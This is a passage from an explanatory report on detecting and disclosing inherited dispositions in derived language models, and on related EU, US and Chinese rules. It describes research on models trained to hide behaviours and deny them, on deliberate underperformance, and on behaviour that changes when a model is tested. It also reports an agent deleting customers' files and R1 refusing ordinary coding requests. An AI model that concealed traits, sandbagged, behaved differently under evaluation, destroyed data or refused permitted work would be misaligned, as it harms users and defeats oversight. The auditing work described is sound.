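Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from unrelated families. They trained a crosscoder, which learns a common dictionary of features for two models, and reserved part of the dictionary for features that only one of them has. When they compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Strengthening the first feature made Qwen produce propaganda, and weakening it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it had refused.

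Most features the method flagged did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs of the crosscoder, the American one in four, and narrower features about subjects such as Taiwan in only two or three. An auditor should therefore repeat the search and confirm each finding with ordinary tests.

Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. They found a similar Communist Party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen base on answers from its own R1 model. The feature could plausibly have come from either the base or the teacher, and diffing alone can't show which.

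### Finding traits in training data and weights

A builder that still has its training data can search it for hidden traits before training a model. SALVE, the method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, looks for a system prompt s that makes the answers in a dataset as probable as possible:

minimise the average of −log p(answer | question, s)

If a teacher model wrote its answers under a hidden prompt, that prompt should in theory fit the answers best. Searching every possible text is impractical, so SALVE first finds a list of numbers that works as a prompt, then has the model put that list into words and keeps the wording that fits the data best. On number sequences from teachers with a preference for a particular animal, 18 of the 20 prompts SALVE recovered named the right animal, while seven other prompt-search methods never recovered one that did.

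SALVE also named the animal when the student model had learned almost nothing from the data. A builder can therefore use it to learn what a dataset might teach, but not what a particular student inherited. SALVE also worked on preference pairs that a biased model had selected, and almost always returned generic prompts for randomly selected pairs. However, the recovered prompts can include invented details, such as a warning about carbohydrates in a prompt that described flattery. The researchers tested only datasets built to carry a trait, so how well SALVE works on ordinary commercial data is unknown.

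If the data are gone, the weights may still help. The weight lens in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* examines the update that a low-rank adapter makes to each weight matrix. It scores a word w as follows:

s(w) = sum over matrices of ‖τ_w · ΔW‖²

Here ΔW is the change to a matrix, and τ_w is the direction that represents the word in the base model. A high score means the update pushes the model's activations strongly along that direction. The lens was tested on 30 students trained on numbers. Among 12,688 English words, it ranked the teacher's favourite animal or colour first for 24 students and in the top ten for all 30. When the choice was limited to 30 animals or 30 colours, it picked the right one for 25 students, compared with at most 17 using the students' own answer probabilities. It also distinguished students with a trait from neutral ones almost perfectly. But a favourite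 colour is a single word, and nobody has shown that the method works for something like a readiness to accept harm.

Another approach trains models to describe their own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, giving each a known habit. They then trained a single adapter that makes any of these copies describe its habit when asked. Anyone can add the adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base model.

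*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then to deny it. An AI agent investigates each model and makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs by chatting with the model and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had another AI model write varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that inspect a model's activations did worse than this tool.

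Shenoy and colleagues report 59% for the introspection adapter and 53% for the next best tool. The figures for the older tools differ between the two papers, so only the six-percentage-point gain within their paper is a fair comparison.

The adapter is worst at revealing behaviours inherited from the base model, which are the ones a downstream builder most needs to know about. When the researchers planted a behaviour in the base model before making the adapter, only 8% to 10% of the model's answers disclosed it, compared with 22% to 26% when they added the same behaviour later. The adapter also produces many false reports, especially about the base model. Answers described deliberate underperformance 33.0% of the time for two models that underperformed on purpose, and 15.8% of the time for models that didn't.

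In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) improved this kind of adapter by averaging the weights of pairs of training models to create new examples. On the smaller AuditBench models, the share of correct self-reports rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 31%, which implies a final rate of only about 20%. Each adapter still works only with the base model it was made for.

### Whether the tests measure values

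Many tests of values make a model choose between fixed answers. These tests are easy to score, but a model that must answer yes or no may appear to hold a view it would never volunteer in conversation. Even a simple question about favourites can mislead. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the original model. That question alone would suggest that both groups had inherited a love of cats, but the first had mostly picked up an association with cats.

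Comparing two models removes some of these errors. If both tend to say yes to everything, the tendency largely cancels out, but not if fine-tuning made one of them more agreeable. The test should therefore include opposing statements and some open questions. Open answers need scoring, which can introduce new errors. Vo and colleagues checked their keyword count against a human and seven AI models from outside the Qwen family. The human agreed with the count on all 340 answers in the sample, and a majority of the AI models agreed on 339. In a separate set of 360 answers, the count still left out 12 that expressed a preference for some other animal.

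A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Asking about a hidden behaviour is especially unreliable, as AuditBench's models show. Some of them, however, flattered users or promoted themselves in ordinary conversation, where the agent easily noticed. An auditor should therefore use prompts that resemble the product's real traffic and score what the model does. This only reduces the problem, since a capable model may still detect an artificial task. If a derivative is better than its parent at spotting tests, a lower rate of bad behaviour could reflect that skill instead of a real improvement. Diffing may help. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used it to track how behaviour related to test awareness emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

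Finally, somebody has to decide which dispositions to test and which answers count as bad. AuditBench's list of "concerning" behaviours includes opposition to AI regulation, which many people would consider a legitimate opinion. Jiralerspong and Bricken filtered their features for potentially concerning ones, and earlier research had led them to expect the political ones. Their results are still informative, but a team with different concerns might have reported different features from the same two models.

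A builder can limit this problem by reporting what a model said, how often and under what conditions, and by publishing the prompts and scoring rules. Readers on either side of the dispute can use a finding like "agreed with Beijing's position in 40% of answers", but "40% biased" is useful only to those who share the author's view of what is neutral. The unrelated comparison model doesn't provide a neutral standard either, because an auditor who compared Qwen with Llama would be measuring one model's political leanings against another's.

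## Passing on a finding about an upstream model

An unwanted tendency that one builder measures may also affect other products that depend on the same upstream model. Software makers have an established routine for reporting flaws, but it was designed for mistakes in code, and parts of it work badly for a model's dispositions.

### How news of a software flaw travels

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a free library used by ClaimsDesk, the insurance program in the earlier example. The news normally travels in six steps:

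1. The researcher privately tells the library's developers, or a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
2. The researcher and the developers agree when to publish, so that there is time to prepare a fix. This is called coordinated disclosure.
3. An organisation authorised to do so under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives the flaw a unique identifier. Log4Shell, for example, is CVE-2021-44228.
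4. The developers publish an advisory that lists the affected versions and the fixed one. OASIS's *Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) Version 2.1* defines a format that lets software read it.
5. ClaimsDesk's customers use a program to check the advisory against their SBOMs.
6. The maker of ClaimsDesk issues a VEX statement on whether the flaw affects its product.

The last step matters because a product can contain a flawed library without being at risk. CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) allows four statuses:

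| Status | Meaning | What the author must add |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | Users need to do nothing | A standard justification or a written explanation |
| Affected | The author recommends action | A statement of what to do |
| Fixed | The product contains a fix | Nothing further |
| Under investigation | Nobody has settled the status yet | Nothing further, but the status should change later |

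CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022) gives five standard justifications for calling a product "not affected" by a flaw. The flawed component may be absent, or present without the flawed code. The product may never run that code, an attacker may have no way to control it, or built-in protections may block the attack. For example, programs that used the OpenSSL library only to generate random numbers were safe from its Heartbleed flaw because they never ran the flawed code.

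Even for ordinary software, the routine has weak points. VEX statements are voluntary, and CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) calls issuing one a business decision for most suppliers. At a forum in July 2026, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers also make it hard to connect an upstream flaw to the products it affects (CVE Program, *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, 2026).

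### CrowdStrike's finding about DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is a useful test case because it concerns both politics and security. The security company tested whether politically sensitive words would make DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. It used the full downloadable model, so filters on DeepSeek's own service can't explain the results.

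The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. In the system prompt, they told the model it was a code-generating assistant and usually added a customer or place irrelevant to the tasks, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They gave each model every task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. An AI judge rated how vulnerable the code was. Compared with a human's ratings of 85 answers, the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

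R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added words, and in 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, though the published figures give about 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Before some of these refusals, R1 had planned the answer in detail in its reasoning.

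The Tibet figure comes from only 250 requests. If the 19% does too, and the answers are all independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about 1 to 16 points. Five answers to the same task are not independent, which would widen the interval, but using the same tasks in both conditions would narrow it. CrowdStrike reports that several of the added phrases had statistically significant effects, but doesn't describe the test or say whether it corrected for multiple comparisons. The overall pattern is more convincing than the 27.2% alone, because several sensitive subjects had the same effect.

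CrowdStrike could not establish the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It tentatively suggests that training R1 to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values also taught it negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", and that these affected the code it wrote. The experiment did not test this explanation.

The results largely held for a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and that model's biases were often more extreme. The tendency may therefore have passed from R1 to the Llama model. But CrowdStrike doesn't name the Western models it used for comparison, so readers can't tell whether the original Llama already behaved this way.

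CrowdStrike's report doesn't mention any advance notice to DeepSeek, any reply from DeepSeek or any notice to the makers of derivative models. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant thoroughly in the setting where they will use it. That is good advice, but a builder whose model is derived from R1 would need to have come across the report to know what to test for.

### Where the routine fails for dispositions

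CrowdStrike could easily have sent DeepSeek a private report, but many AI companies have not said whether they want such reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that only 46 actively encouraged reports of AI vulnerabilities. The most common approach was to leave existing policies unchanged, without addressing such vulnerabilities.

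The case for delaying publication is also weaker. Software makers ask for a delay because attackers could use the details before a fix exists. R1's tendency can do harm without an attacker, since a programmer working for a Tibetan organisation could get worse code just by describing the job. A delay would leave such users exposed while DeepSeek worked on a new model. Delaying still makes sense for a backdoor that only its creator knows how to trigger.

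#### No CVE identifier

A CVE identifier would give everyone a common name for the finding, but the CVE programme mostly covers other kinds of problem. According to NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, the programme's policy is that an identifier requires a weakness that violates confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA, which publishes both models and the software that runs them, argues that bias and other statistical behaviour don't qualify. It allows one possible exception for weights that an attacker has deliberately poisoned during training.

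That is NVIDIA's view, not a ruling by the CVE programme. In October 2025 the programme's AI working group presented draft guidance to the CVE Board (2025) and emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves, which leaves room for exceptions.

NVIDIA suggests asking whether the model failed in a way that violated a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to one model that an identifier would help users fix it. R1's tendency arguably meets the second condition. The first is harder to meet, because nobody broke into R1 and the weakness appears in software built with the code it generates. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains the CVE list, takes a similar approach in its separate catalogue of weakness types. The April 2026 version of MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* has four entries,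 including "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output". That entry could apply to a coding tool that used R1's output without checking it, but none of the four describes a model's values or political leanings.

#### No clean list of affected versions

An advisory for a software flaw can usually give a range, such as every version before 2.15.0, but a model's disposition can differ between related models and even between copies of the same model. DeepSeek-V3 suppressed far fewer political answers than R1 did, and an 8-bit copy of R1 1776 refused topics that the full-precision file discussed. An advisory for a disposition therefore has to list the exact files that someone tested and treat the behaviour of all others as unknown.

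DeepSeek also can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve CVE identifiers for server-side issues, but it does assign them for flaws in software it distributes, including flaws that users must act to resolve. Open-weight models are like distributed software in that users have to replace their own copies, so they depend more on being told about flaws.

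The upstream developer also doesn't know who these users are, just as Apache had no customer list when Log4Shell became public. Tags on Hugging Face would reveal only some of them.

#### No standard way to report a clean test

A VEX statement could still help a derivative's maker reassure its customers, but none of the five standard justifications fits. All five are reasons why flawed code is missing or harmless. A fine-tuned model still contains its base's weights in altered form, and nobody can identify the part that causes a disposition and show that it has been removed. The maker can only report that it tested the model and found a low rate of the behaviour. CISA allows a written explanation like this in place of a standard justification, but software can't easily interpret one.

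The label "fixed" is just as awkward. The fix may be another round of fine-tuning. Whoever makes it has to repeat the original test on the new file, preferably with new prompts in case the training covered the old ones. Derivatives of the old file stay unfixed until their makers rebuild and test them.

### Who accepts findings about behaviour

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 schemes for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three let people report anonymously, and eight had a process for sharing reports with other organisations. Some accepted only security vulnerabilities, and the schemes run by AI developers covered only the developer's own systems. The researchers found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors, even when the same flaw might affect the competitors' systems too.

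They also built a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, which accepts any flaw, defined as conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This broad scope follows *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and others that called for better ways for outsiders to disclose flaws. A reporter fills in at least six fields, and the tool can send the report to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. Longpre and colleagues left the problem of flaws spreading through fine-tuning for future work, so the tool can reach the developer of R1 more easily than it can reach downstream builders.

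*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a promising way to close that gap. Coordination centres would label each report with the models it concerns, and organisations would subscribe to the labels they cared about. In the paper's example, Meta subscribes to "Llama 3.3". A start-up that had fine-tuned Llama 3.3 could do the same, even if Meta did not know it existed, but it would need to know its model's lineage, including any teacher models.

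The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) already accepts measurements of how a named model behaves. It sorts reports into four types, ranging from an "issue", which is based on a few samples, to a "detection", which is a measurement that passes a threshold or statistical test. Its entries include automated tests of Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, one of which checks whether the model continues text containing slurs. An older entry, described in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, concerns gender bias in BERT, a language model that many developers have fine-tuned.

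AVID's organisers have stopped adding entries to its separate list of vulnerabilities. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar explains that new submissions remain "reports" because the community has not yet agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. This is a sensible compromise, since a builder can learn from a measurement before people agree on how to classify it.

| Channel | Does it accept findings about dispositions? | Main limit |
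|---|---|---|
| CVE programme | Generally not | Requires a security weakness; poisoned weights may qualify |
| OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* (2025) | No | Directs reports about model behaviour to other channels |
| AVID | Yes, as reports | No new vulnerability entries for now |
| FLARE-AI | Yes | Does not yet follow flaws through fine-tuning |
| AI Incident Database | Sometimes | Collects incidents that have appeared in the news |
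| OECD incident monitor | It has recorded at least one | Sorts events into incidents and hazards |

The last row refers to CrowdStrike's own work. In September 2025, two months before the full report, OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classified an earlier account of the experiment as an AI incident because of "indirect harm". "Hazard" fits better, because CrowdStrike had run a test. Longpre and colleagues reserve "incident" for real events that have already led to harm, loss or a policy violation, and use "hazard" for conditions that may lead to an incident.

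### Whether a political lean is a defect

People who disagree about Tibet can still agree that the higher rate of vulnerabilities in CrowdStrike's report is a defect, because hardly anyone wants insecure code. It is harder to agree on whether the refusals to work for Falun Gong are a defect. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so a developer could see the refusals as compliance with the law, while a human rights group that had built a product on R1 would see them as a serious fault.

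The definition of a flaw as a policy violation leaves open whose policy counts. A refusal can follow the upstream developer's policy but break the downstream builder's. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as a reportable flaw involves choices about acceptable behaviour, and that others may dispute their categories.

Developers can reasonably defend a political lean as a product choice when they state it openly. Newspapers have points of view too, and anyone who dislikes a model's lean can pick another model. This defence is much weaker when buyers can't see the lean, or when the developer never intended it and doesn't know about it. A builder who inherits the lean from a teacher model may not have chosen it.

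The remaining option is to disclose the behaviour as a fact, without judging it. The CVE programme has faced a similar question about software flaws whose existence or importance is disputed. When the CVE Board discussed this in October 2025, some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make a final decision. Others preferred to keep both sides' views in the record and let downstream users decide what to do in their own circumstances.

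For contested values, the second approach is better. No panel is likely to settle the status of Taiwan to everyone's satisfaction, but both sides can check how often a model gives a particular answer. The upstream notice should therefore report the behaviour. A long list of rates may still leave a busy builder unsure what to do, so each builder should judge the behaviour against its own written policy. If a model breaks its developer's published policy, the developer can fairly call that a defect too.

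### A sample notice

The insurer's audit in the previous section, whose results are invented, can serve as an example. Suppose the insurer tells the large company that made the base model about the missing right to appeal. A consumer charity that has fine-tuned the same base model then runs the same 430 prompts on its own model and finds eight omissions.

The large company could publish one notice covering both derivatives. This version borrows its main fields from VEX and adds the test results:

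```
NOTICE        LC-BEHAVIOUR-004, version 2
Author        Large Company (developer of the base model)
First issued  2026-11-16      Updated  2026-11-30
Behaviour     When a customer asks about a rejected claim,
              the draft leaves out the right to appeal.
Found in      Base 1.0: 52 of 430 drafts (12.1%)
Conditions    English; no system prompt; one draft per prompt
Evidence      Prompts and scoring rules attached
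Policy        Omissions should stay below 5%.
              95% interval entirely above 5%: affected
              95% interval entirely below 5%: not affected
              Otherwise: under investigation

Statement 1 covers the hobbyist's 4-bit file (SHA-256 hash attached), which derives from the start-up's fine-tune of Base 1.0. The file is listed as affected, and the insurer's test gave a result of 45 of 430 (10.5%; interval 7.9% to 13.7%). A person should check every rejection letter, and any replacement file needs retesting before use.

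STATEMENT 2
Product       Charity's fine-tune (SHA-256 hash attached)
Lineage       Base 1.0 > charity's fine-tune
Status        NOT AFFECTED
Result        8 of 430 (1.9%; interval 0.9% to 3.6%)
Tested by     The charity
Explanation   Tested under the conditions above. Nobody has
              established why the rate is lower.
```

"Not affected" here means that the rate meets the stated policy; the behaviour may still occur. If the charity held itself to a stricter limit of 1%, the same result would mean "under investigation", because the interval includes 1%. The notice gives the counts as well as the status, so readers can apply their own limits.

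The notice also does not name a cause, because these tests can't show why the charity's rate is lower or where the 4-bit file's omissions came from.

Each status applies to one file under one set of conditions. If somebody quantises the charity's model, the copy has a new hash, and it has no status until someone tests it. VEX follows the same rule, since CISA specifies that a product without a statement has no default status. The charity would also need another test before using its model in Welsh or adding a system prompt.

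The insurer will see the notice because its own audit prompted it. Another company using the same 4-bit file could find the notice by searching for the file's hash or by following the lineage back to Base 1.0. If that company has fine-tuned the file, the hash will no longer match, and the company will depend on the start-up and the hobbyist having recorded where their models came from.

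## What law and purchasing rules require

Publishing such a notice is voluntary, but the law requires some developers to disclose how they built their models, and the US government asks its suppliers further questions. Most of these rules concern capabilities, copyright, security or a supplier's nationality, so an inherited disposition can fall outside all of them.

### What the EU's AI Act makes developers disclose

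The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, have applied since 2 August 2025. Whoever places such a model on the EU market is its provider. Under Article 53, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, and show it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models;
- give documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own systems;
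- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The documentation for other companies has to help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, such as the architecture, the licence, and the type and origin of the training data. The list has no entry for a base model, a teacher or a judge, though a developer might reveal a teacher when it describes where its data came from. The list doesn't include test results either, so a company building on the model may never see results that the AI Office can demand.

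Providers don't have to prepare either set of documentation if they release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows commercial use, and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. A company that builds on an open-weight model may therefore be entitled to less documentation than one that pays for a closed model. It can inspect the weights, but it can't tell from them which model was the teacher.

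Open-source providers still have to publish the summary of training content, which is the nearest thing in EU law to a lineage record. The Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, includes questions about which existing model, if any, the provider modified and which models on the market generated any synthetic training data. It has no questions about behaviour. A company in Thinking Machines Lab's position would probably have to name Kimi K2.5 in the summary, even though Inkling's model card doesn't.

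An amendment to the EU AI Act took effect in late July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it moves the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, bans further uses of AI and gives the AI Office more power. Your AI Reference's *EU AI Act omnibus political agreement*, written before the final vote, reports that model providers' core duties stay the same and that penalties for those providers were due to start on 2 August 2026.

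CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office alone now oversees a system if the same company made both the system and its underlying model. A company that builds on someone else's model will usually answer to a national authority instead.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

A company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. As a rule of thumb for this legal test, the Commission's *General FAQ* says a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original model.

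A modifier may not know how much compute was used to train the original model, since few developers publish the figure. According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier that can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold of one-third of 10^25 operations for an original model with systemic risk, or one-third of 10^23 for any other.

Cursor's Composer 2 would be well over the threshold. Cursor said the Kimi K2.5 base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used to train the finished model, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the original model's, or about nine times the threshold. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it is probably the provider of a new model and has to publish a summary that names Kimi K2.5. The rest of the documentation only has to cover Cursor's own changes.

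Computing power is a sensible measure of how much capability a company has added, but a poor measure of changes in disposition. Tang and Yen changed a model's attitude to harm with only 22 short scenarios, which would have taken a negligible fraction of the computing power set by the threshold. The three properties in the legal test also don't clearly include values, unless a change in values creates a systemic risk.

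According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, an upstream developer stays responsible for its model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market. A European company that ignores such an exclusion and builds the model into its product may become the provider, taking on the developer's duties for a model it knows little about.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

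The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and for devices that contain it. Manufacturers will have to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) covering at least a product's top-level components. *Cyber Resilience Act*, a guide by the Italian software company noze, dates this duty from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers need not publish the SBOM, but authorities can ask for it. A base model might count as a component if its weights ship with the product, but a teacher or judge model almost certainly would not.

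The duty to report security problems began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers have 24 hours to send a first warning about a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, 72 hours for a fuller notification and 14 days for the final report. The reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers older products, but Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that manufacturers don't have to search their past products for problems.

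Few inherited dispositions would qualify as actively exploited vulnerabilities, which TechTarget describes as security flaws that someone has used in a real attack. That definition rules out a political slant. CrowdStrike's finding about DeepSeek-R1 comes closer, but the manufacturer would have to report only a flaw in its own product that attackers had used, not the model's tendency to write such flaws.

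It is harder to say whether a manufacturer must report an agent that destroys customers' files. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, including events that compromise sensitive data. If an agent like the ones Dang and colleagues trained wiped a customer's records without any attacker, a cautious manufacturer might well report it. The Commission's July 2026 guidance is not binding, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

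### A start-up that fine-tunes an open model

Suppose that the start-up in the insurer's lineage is in Lyon. The large company's base model has 30 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. The start-up trained it on 20,000 sample answers of about 500 tokens each and went through them three times, which makes 30 million tokens. A common estimate of the operations used in training is 6 × parameters × tokens:

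base model: 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24

one-third of that: 9 × 10^23

fine-tuning: 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^6) = 5.4 × 10^18

The start-up used about 1/170,000 of the computing power that would make it a provider. It would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

The licence determines what the start-up is entitled to receive. The base model falls below the 10^25 presumption, so if its licence is fully open source, the start-up gets only the public summary of training content and whatever else the large company chooses to publish. If the licence is not fully open source, for example because it restricts commercial use, the start-up can also expect the documentation for builders.

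The AI Act doesn't require the start-up to keep a record of the fine-tuning as such. But the start-up would be wise to keep the calculation above, the hash of the base model and its training data, in case an authority asks why it doesn't consider itself a provider.

The start-up counts only as a modifier, so it does not have to publish anything about the model's origins. The insurer therefore has no right under the AI Act to learn that a commercial chatbot wrote the 20,000 answers. The hobbyist does not have to publish anything about the origins of the 4-bit copy either, because quantisation involves little or no training.

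The start-up would have more duties if it sold a finished system. It would have to ensure that users of a public chatbot are told they are dealing with AI, and that any text the system generates is marked as artificial. This summer's amendments set 2 December 2026 as the deadline for marking. If the start-up sold a program for customers to install, it would also already have to report exploited vulnerabilities, and would have to draw up an SBOM from December 2027.

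The AI Act comes closest to covering inherited behaviour in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers of these systems will have to examine the training data for biases likely to harm people or lead to illegal discrimination. A start-up that sold such a system would have to check its own 20,000 training answers, but it could hardly examine the base model's 15 trillion tokens.

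### US purchasing rules on "unbiased" AI

The United States has addressed political slant more directly, but only for models that the government buys. An executive order of 23 July 2025 set out the principles that these language models must be truthful and politically neutral. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explains how agencies should apply them.

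Since 11 December 2025, agencies have had to write the principles into new contracts for language models. They must always ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way for users to complain about biased answers. A thorough model card might name the base model and teachers, but the memorandum doesn't require it to.

If an agency wants more assurance, it can ask further questions. Several of them would be very useful to a downstream builder:

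- what training took place outside the United States, and in which country;
- whether anyone changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules;
- how the vendor tested for bias, and with what results;
- how the model performs in different languages, where this is relevant;
- what a vendor that didn't develop the model has added, such as fine-tuning, filters or a system prompt.

None of these questions mentions a base model, teacher or judge. The memorandum acknowledges that a reseller will usually know less than the original developer. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

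An American company trained NVIDIA's Bolt, so asking about foreign training might turn up nothing. Only an agency that asked for results in Simplified Chinese would have learned of the model's answers about Taiwan. The memorandum suggests testing models with pairs of prompts on political topics, much as Ko did.

The neutrality principle also has a gap for inherited behaviour. Under it, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. If a vendor's model inherits a slant from a teacher model without the vendor knowing, the vendor has not encoded it intentionally. The model could still violate the first half of the principle, which bars models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract.

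The rules exempt national security systems and models that an agency downloads under a free, open-source licence, though the agency should still check those models before use. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) applied the rules to contracts in which AI is a predominant function but excluded its management and operating contracts for now. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office renews it.

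### China's content rules

For a vendor asked about changes made to a model for a foreign government, China's rules are the first to consider. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, and they require developers to use foundation models from lawful sources.

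In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued technical requirements that went further. A company that built a public service on someone else's foundation model had to choose one registered with the authorities. The service had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones. The acceptable sample included questions about China's political system and history. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025.

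A developer can't pass a test like that by having its model refuse everything political. This may help explain why R1 mostly answered with stock praise instead of refusing, and why newer Qwen models refuse less but repeat the government's account more. However, nobody has shown that the rules caused either pattern.

The Chinese measures don't apply to services that aren't offered to the public in China, so a French company that downloads Chinese weights has no duty to uphold socialist values, but the model may still reflect them. Webster writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Chinese models have "some degree of political discipline built into the weights themselves at release". The degree varies because a developer can also satisfy the authorities with filters, as Alibaba seems to have done with QwQ-32B. The rules are therefore a good reason to test a Chinese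 model for political slant, but they don't show how much slant it has.

The European, American and Chinese rules require the following disclosures:

| Rule | Who discloses | To whom | Base | Teacher | Judge | Behavioural tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, documentation for builders | Model provider, unless exempt as open source | Companies building on the model | No entry | Perhaps, as a source of data | No entry | No entry |
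| AI Act, public summary | Every model provider | The public | Yes | Yes, if it generated training data | No clear entry | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, SBOM from December 2027 | Manufacturer | Authorities, on request | Perhaps, as a component | No | No | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturer | National cybersecurity team and ENISA | No | No | No | No, only exploited flaws and severe incidents |
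| US memorandum, minimum | Vendor | The agency buying the model | If the model card names it | If the model card names it | If the model card names it | Any scores on the card |
| US memorandum, further questions | Vendor, if the agency asks | The agency buying the model | Not directly | Not directly | Not directly | Yes, for bias |
| Chinese measures | Provider of a public service | Regulator | Must have a lawful source | No | No | Security assessment for some services |

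The G7's elements for an AI bill of materials cover teachers more clearly than most of these rules do, but they are voluntary.

### Restrictions on Chinese models

US law also restricts some models because of who made them. In December 2025, Congress barred the Pentagon from using AI made by DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer and certain other companies, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The same act keeps DeepSeek off the intelligence agencies' systems. Freshfields says the ban also covers contractors when they work on defence or intelligence contracts.

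The Department of Homeland Security has ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. The order is dated 24 July 2026 and was published on 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that agencies can request exceptions, for example if removal would disrupt critical work. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

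The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, proposed a far broader rule in March. The draft clause would have banned AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities" from work on GSA contracts (Jenner & Block, *AI for GSA contractors*). That would probably have excluded Harvey's Tenet, an American product built on a Chinese base model. Industry strongly criticised the draft, and in June the agency published a revised proposal that focuses on protecting data in language models (Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*).

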